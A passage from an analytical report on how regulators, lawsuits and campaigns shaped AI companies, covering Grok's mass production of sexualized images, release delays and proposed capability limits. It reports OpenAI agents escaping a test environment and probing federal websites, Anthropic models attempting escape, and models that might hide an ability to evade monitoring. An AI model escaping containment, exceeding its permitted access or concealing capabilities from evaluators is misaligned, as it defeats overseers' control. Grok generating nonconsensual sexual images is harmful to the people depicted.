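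Whether the new terms matter depends on the people who apply them. When the deal closed, the two boards had almost the same directors, so the charity was largely supervising itself. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, it attributed the decision to its own framework and the evidence of danger, and did not say that the committee had used its power. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states that sued in October treated the company's nonprofit status as part of a façade of safety.

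### Grok's images

The fastest of the three changes came at xAI, which had disclosed little and was enjoying the attention. Its chatbot, Grok, has a public account on X, which xAI also owned. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and on the 31st Musk shared an image it had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

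The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which Musk had sued in 2023, put the total at about three million, including 23,000 images of children. It estimated the second figure from 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The group also counted swimwear as sexual, so some of the 23,000 images may not be illegal everywhere. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) nevertheless treats the figure as a minimum for child sexual abuse material.

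| When in 2026 | Outside pressure | What X or xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 January | The European Commission calls the images illegal. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, gives X until the 9th to explain itself | Limits image-making through Grok on X to paying users (8th) |
| 9–14 January | Indonesia (10th) and Malaysia (11th) block Grok. Ofcom (12th) and California (14th) open investigations | Stops Grok's X account from putting real people in revealing clothing, and blocks such images within X where they are illegal (14th) |
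| 15 January–1 February | The Philippines announces a ban (15th). California demands that xAI stop (16th). The EU opens an investigation (26th) | Gives Indonesia a written promise to obey its laws |
| June | WIRED finds sexualized fakes of famous women on Grok's site | Removes the ones it was shown |
| By October | Ofcom finds gaps in X's age checks for pornography | Closes them at once |

X's first step, a paywall, came before any country had blocked Grok but a day before a deadline that RTTNews reported Ofcom had set, so outrage alone may not have prompted it. Lawmakers and victims called the paywall "insulting" and "not effective", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. X went further only after two countries had blocked the service and two more authorities had opened investigations.

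The wording of the second step is the best evidence of why the company acted. X told users it would block the images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). People were also angry in places where the images were lawful, so a company responding mainly to anger would have had little reason to limit the block to places where they were illegal.

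Commercial self-interest explains the change less well. X's head of product said that a four-day surge in early January had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. X did face one commercial threat, which was removal from app stores. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to drop X, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, and losing access to phones could have cost X more than a fine. NBC News reported in 2026 that Apple had told the senators in a letter that it had found X and Grok in breach of its rules in January, rejected a Grok update and warned that the app could be removed from its store. If that warning came before the 14th, it could help explain why X applied part of its second step worldwide.

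Researchers had less to do with the first changes. An analysis by the Paris group AI Forensics appeared in the week before the second step, but the two largest counts came out on 22 January, after both steps. Anyone on X could see the images, so governments didn't need research to know what was happening.

Testing mattered more once the curbs were in place. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized versions, often saying that the subject had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) in late January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The drop could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every time, so blocking these requests was feasible.

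X had restricted the publicly visible part of Grok, but users could still make such images in private on the separate app and website. British law had a similar gap. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could investigate X but not the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. It is unclear whether xAI left the private version alone because regulators couldn't reach it or because nobody was watching, and each would need a different remedy.

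The blocks were brief. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs on 23 January, according to Dataconomy, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February with a warning that it could reverse the decision. The investigations have been slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, without findings. The regulator can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission had not finished its investigation by 3 December. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual reports on risks to its users had mentioned Grok.

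The EU's new legal ban on AI systems that undress people was partly a response to Grok, according to Vaid (2026) in *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* credits the ban jointly to the scandal, the regulators and a group of 57 members of the European Parliament. Unlike X's January promise, the ban covers other companies and doesn't depend on Musk's continued consent. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

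### Victims and legal power

The three companies responded at very different speeds. X restricted Grok's public account two weeks after Musk's post. OpenAI gave up its first restructuring plan in a little over four months, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats with minors a year after Garcia's lawsuit. The slowest case was the one in which children had died, so the severity of the harm doesn't explain the order.

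Legal power explains it better. Governments could cut X off from a whole country overnight, and two officials could withhold a consent that OpenAI needed by a deadline. The families had to persuade a court that a chatbot had caused a death. Broad public anger mattered in the cases of Grok and the children but not in OpenAI's restructuring, which few ordinary customers followed. Specialists in charity law were enough there because the two officials had the authority to act and a reason to listen.

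Legal threat seems to have been the hardest lever to do without in these cases, while public anger and research could partly replace each other, although Apple's warning makes this less certain for Grok. The pattern does not hold for every change. OpenAI dropped its exit agreements within days without being ordered to, but it gave up almost nothing by doing so. These three cases also can't show how often one lever fails alone, since each was chosen because outsiders used several. A fair test would need a list of complaints that researchers published and nobody took up, along with companies' responses to them.

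### Harms that have not happened yet

Many people who worry about advanced AI would object that we can learn little from these cases about the risks that concern them most. A grieving parent can sue and a humiliated woman can show a minister the image, but nobody can yet do either over a pandemic that a model might help to cause next year. If it did happen, the damage could exceed everything the developer owned, so the threat of having to pay for it deters developers less than it should. The public is also less easily moved by such risks, as the British trial on motivation found.

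The objection is strong against relying on damages but weaker against official consent, because California and Delaware acted on OpenAI's restructuring before anyone could show that the new structure had caused harm, and they got a committee with the power to stop a release. Charity law let them do this only because OpenAI started as a charity. Most other developers did not, so a legislature would have to create an equivalent power over them.

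A near miss can also make it possible to use existing law against a future risk. The suits that eight states filed in October are mostly about consumers and children, but they also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Those claims can succeed only if a judge accepts that careless testing is unlawful even when nobody was physically hurt. If a judge does, researchers' findings about a model that has not yet caused a disaster could become evidence in court.

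## Has any lever slowed development or release?

Many people who worry about future harms want time more than any particular safeguard. They argue that researchers and legislators will be better prepared for the most capable models if those models arrive later. Some releases have come late and some training has stopped, but neither means that the industry as a whole has slowed.

### What counts as slowing

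News reports often blur the difference between delaying development and delaying release. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model, so there was nothing to release yet. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) described this in one place as holding off a release and in another as delaying pretraining.

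A release delay is the time between the planned date and the actual one. Outsiders who don't know the planned date have to compare the launch with an earlier one in another country or for a smaller group of users.

A halted training run is better measured in computing power than in days. During the halt, the company can use the chips for another project, and its researchers can keep designing the next model. Only someone with access to the company's logs could tell how much work stopped.

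The industry has slowed only if the best model available from anyone falls behind the earlier trend. Suppose the leading developer is L weeks ahead of its nearest competitor and stops for d weeks. The date on which somebody reaches the next level of capability then slips by the smaller of the two:

min(d, L)

If Halden is four weeks ahead of Corvid and stops for ten weeks, Corvid reaches the next level first, only four weeks later than Halden would have. If Corvid stops instead, the next level isn't delayed, because Halden still reaches it on schedule.

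### The letter that asked for six months

In an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

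No developer announced a pause. In May Google released its PaLM 2 model and said that its successor, Gemini, was already in training. In December it presented Gemini as better than GPT-4 on most tests, so Google had spent part of the six months training the kind of model the letter asked developers not to train. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, and Musk announced xAI the same month.

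OpenAI came closest to complying. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, and he told the Senate in May that it had no plans to start within six months. But he had criticized the letter, and OpenAI probably would not have started that soon anyway, since it had taken nearly three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### A ban, and two hunger strikes

In October 2025 the same institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. None of the leading developers stopped. The statement set no deadline and defined no test for when a model was getting too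 close to superintelligence, so a developer could carry on without clearly defying it.

Protesters have made more specific demands. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of the protest group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that lasted about a month. Two others fasted outside Google DeepMind's office in London. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other AI companies did too. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

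Hassabis told an interviewer in January 2026 that he would probably favour a pause if every other company and country joined. That is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but Hassabis risked little by saying it, because the other companies and countries are not close to agreeing to a pause.

### What the organizers say they achieved

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told the Guardian in September 2023 that he had not expected the letter to make companies stop. He thought the letter had made it respectable to voice alarm about AI, and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the summit Britain was about to host.

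There is some evidence that the open letter influenced lawmakers. In April 2023, a group of European Parliament members negotiating the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns, and called for a world summit and rules on very powerful AI. Few open letters get such a prompt response with a stated reason. But before the letter, ChatGPT had already drawn parliaments' attention to AI, and EU governments had proposed in 2022 that the Act cover general-purpose systems. The letter probably deserves more credit for the attention lawmakers gave AI than for what the laws require.

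None of the American or European laws that followed the letter orders a pause. The letter may still have contributed to one indirectly, if it helped bring about Britain's summit and the summit helped shape the framework under which OpenAI restricted Astra. Each of these steps is uncertain, and the resulting delay, more than three years after the letter, lasted a few weeks.

The July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies may have lengthened pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic, or made the companies more willing to talk about them. Both companies endorsed the statement within hours, and by early September both had disclosed that they had paused some training. Nolan reported that Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked online whether this was a "success story" for the statement. However, both companies attributed their pauses to accidents, and OpenAI's first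 halts came straight after the Hugging Face break-in, before the statement appeared.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Regulators have delayed products more reliably than campaigners have. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, announced that OpenAI had to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited a leak of users' chat titles and payment details, ChatGPT's false statements about real people, and the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI then blocked Italian users from ChatGPT.

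The Garante listed its conditions on 12 April, and OpenAI restored the service on the 28th, after four weeks offline. By then the company had explained what personal data it used for training and given Europeans a form to object to that use. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. OpenAI also promised to build a stronger age check.

The order clearly caused these changes, but the age check was a button that a child could click. OpenAI kept training models throughout, and ChatGPT stayed available almost everywhere else.

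In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek, which had replied that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights of its models.

### Late launches in the European Union

Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after Ireland's data-protection regulator said it had not received enough information. Google launched it a month later with clearer privacy notices and more user controls.

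Meta waited much longer. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta said it could offer only a second-rate product without those posts, and it put off launching its Meta AI assistant in Europe. In March 2025 it launched a text-only version not trained on EU users' data, which suggests it could have offered something earlier.

In July 2024 Meta had also said it would not release a model that handled images in the EU, because the regulatory environment there was "unpredictable". Companies that lobby against a law have a reason to blame it for late products, and Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, whose data-protection law was almost the same. Its objection was therefore mainly to how EU regulators applied the law, or it was using the delay to press them for looser rules.

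OpenAI's video generator Sora may have been delayed in Europe for reasons other than EU law. It opened in the United States in December 2024 and reached the EU and Britain together 12 weeks later. EU law alone can't explain the delay in Britain. OpenAI gave little explanation, but it had to suspend new accounts at launch because so many people tried to sign up, so it may have been short of computing power.

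### The delays side by side

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents had got out of a secure test environment the weekend before, despite the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with internet access barred during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

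Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei said the company would delay pretraining for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that he also moved more than 100 technical staff to such work. Moving them could slow the company more than the delay alone.

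The table covers the delays and interruptions that companies or officials have made public and that appear in this reference.

| Company and product | Lever or cause | Length | What changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data-protection order | 4 weeks | Privacy notice, objection form, age declaration |
| Baidu: Ernie Bot, 2023 | Chinese approval rules | 5½ months from unveiling to full opening | Officials approved it |
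| Google: Bard in the EU, 2023 | Irish regulator's questions | About a month | Clearer notices, more user controls |
| Meta: Meta AI in the EU, 2024–25 | Irish regulator's request | About 9 months | Text-only version without EU users' data |
| OpenAI: Sora in the EU and Britain, 2024–25 | Unclear | 12 weeks | Nothing disclosed |
| xAI: Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia, 2026 | National blocks | 12 and 22 days | Limits on sexualized images of real people |
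| OpenAI: ChatGPT's adult mode, 2026 | Employees, advisers and investors | Indefinite | OpenAI shelved it |
| Anthropic: general release of a Mythos-class model, 2026 | Company's own decision | About 2 months | Stronger safeguards, sold as Fable 5 |
| Anthropic: Fable 5, 2026 | Export-control order | 18 days offline | New classifier, earlier access for officials |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6, 2026 | White House request | Late June to July; planned date unknown | More government tests, results unpublished |
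| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Accident and safety framework | 2 weeks; longer for the largest run | Closer monitoring, tighter security |
| Anthropic: unreleased models, summer 2026 | Accidents | "Several weeks" | Automatic blocking of escape attempts |
| OpenAI: latest models, September 2026 | Another escape | About a week | No internet access in frontier training |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Company's own safety standard | Cancelled | Nothing disclosed |
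| Anthropic: next model's pretraining, 2026–27 | Company's own decision | At least 6 weeks | Staff moved to security and alignment |

The Mythos row comes from Albergotti, who noted that in early April Anthropic had called the model too dangerous for the public. Anthropic put a more heavily guarded version on general sale in June.

Regulators caused the longest delays with a known end date, but those affected one country or region at a time. The four training delays in the table all followed an accident or a decision by the company's own managers. No protest, lawsuit or government order is publicly known to have stopped a training run. The table is also biased towards delays that somebody announced, so it would not include a company that quietly held a model back for a month of extra tests.

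### How long is six weeks?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. Its two-week halt was less than 4 per cent of that interval. Anthropic released Fable 5 a little over a year after Claude Opus 4. The 18 days offline were about 5 per cent of that interval, and the six-week postponement is about 11 per cent.

Another way to judge the scale is by what models can do. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic says that the length of task a model can reliably complete, measured by how long it takes a person, now doubles about every four months. If a delay of d months pushes back all progress, models at a given date handle tasks shorter by a factor of

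2^(d/4)

A six-week pause reduces the length of the tasks a model can manage by a factor of about 1.3, for example from ten hours to nearly eight. For the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for, the factor would be about 2.8. These figures are upper limits, because research continues during a pause.

Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right about the race between companies, but developers are moving faster overall, even though they pause more often than they used to. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a company that loses six weeks of the year still makes as much progress in that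 year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Ortutay. One day's trading is weak evidence, and buyers may have been reacting to something else, but the rise counts against the idea that a listed company can't say it is slowing down without hurting its share price.

### The proposal for capability limits

Developers now ask for a general slowdown. In June 2026, five days before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier development (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

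On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. Before passing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a "way of saying there are no limits." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

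That is too harsh, because the proposal does include something to measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, at each of N points in a text. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They can measure it after pretraining, before the model learns to act as an assistant, so a limit based on the loss could take effect early.

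Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss figures, which developers rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

- Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
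- A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's general ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual dangers but harder to agree on, and a model that recognizes a test of its ability to evade monitoring could hide that ability. Loss might serve as an early warning, with the other measures determining whether a developer may continue.

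### What could make a limit hold

A better measure would not make companies obey a limit based on it. Public pressure is a poor way to enforce one, because customers can't see a model's loss and mostly object to delays. Employees are better placed to help, because they know what their company is training and can tell outsiders.

Evaluators embedded in the companies could check the figures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. As in the invented race between Halden and Corvid, a promise to be careful as long as a competitor is careful works only if each company can see what the other does. Embedded evaluators could give each company that information and so make a voluntary limit last longer, but they could not stop a company from leaving the agreement.

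Within one country, only a law could do that. Amodei has asked for one that would block the training or deployment of models past certain levels unless safety had improved to match. Such a law would bind even a developer that refused to sign a pact. The main obstacle in the United States is political. Condon reported that President Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers.

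A national limit would still leave developers abroad free to catch up. Suppose American companies are L months ahead and slow to a fraction f of their normal pace while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead then lasts for

L / (1 − f)

months. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so at half speed it would last at most one to two years. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, they would slow down too and the lead would last longer. Amodei's answer is to hold China back by other means. Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports, all aimed at China's access to advanced chips. Chip controls suit this purpose because the largest training runs need many thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide than software. But they are a way to win time, and a lasting limit would need China's agreement and some way to inspect both sides.

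Open-weight models are even harder to limit, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A limit has to apply before publication, and even then it might not hold, because users can train the model further and add abilities that loss doesn't measure. The industry is also divided. Days before the employees' statement in July, most large technology companies, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter asking the government to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed it after a short delay and Anthropic did not, according to The AI Daily Brief.

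OpenAI expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If they do, a limit on the leading companies can delay the most dangerous abilities but can't keep them out of general use. The delay would last only about as long as open models take to catch up, and it would most help people who can use the time to repair vulnerable systems.
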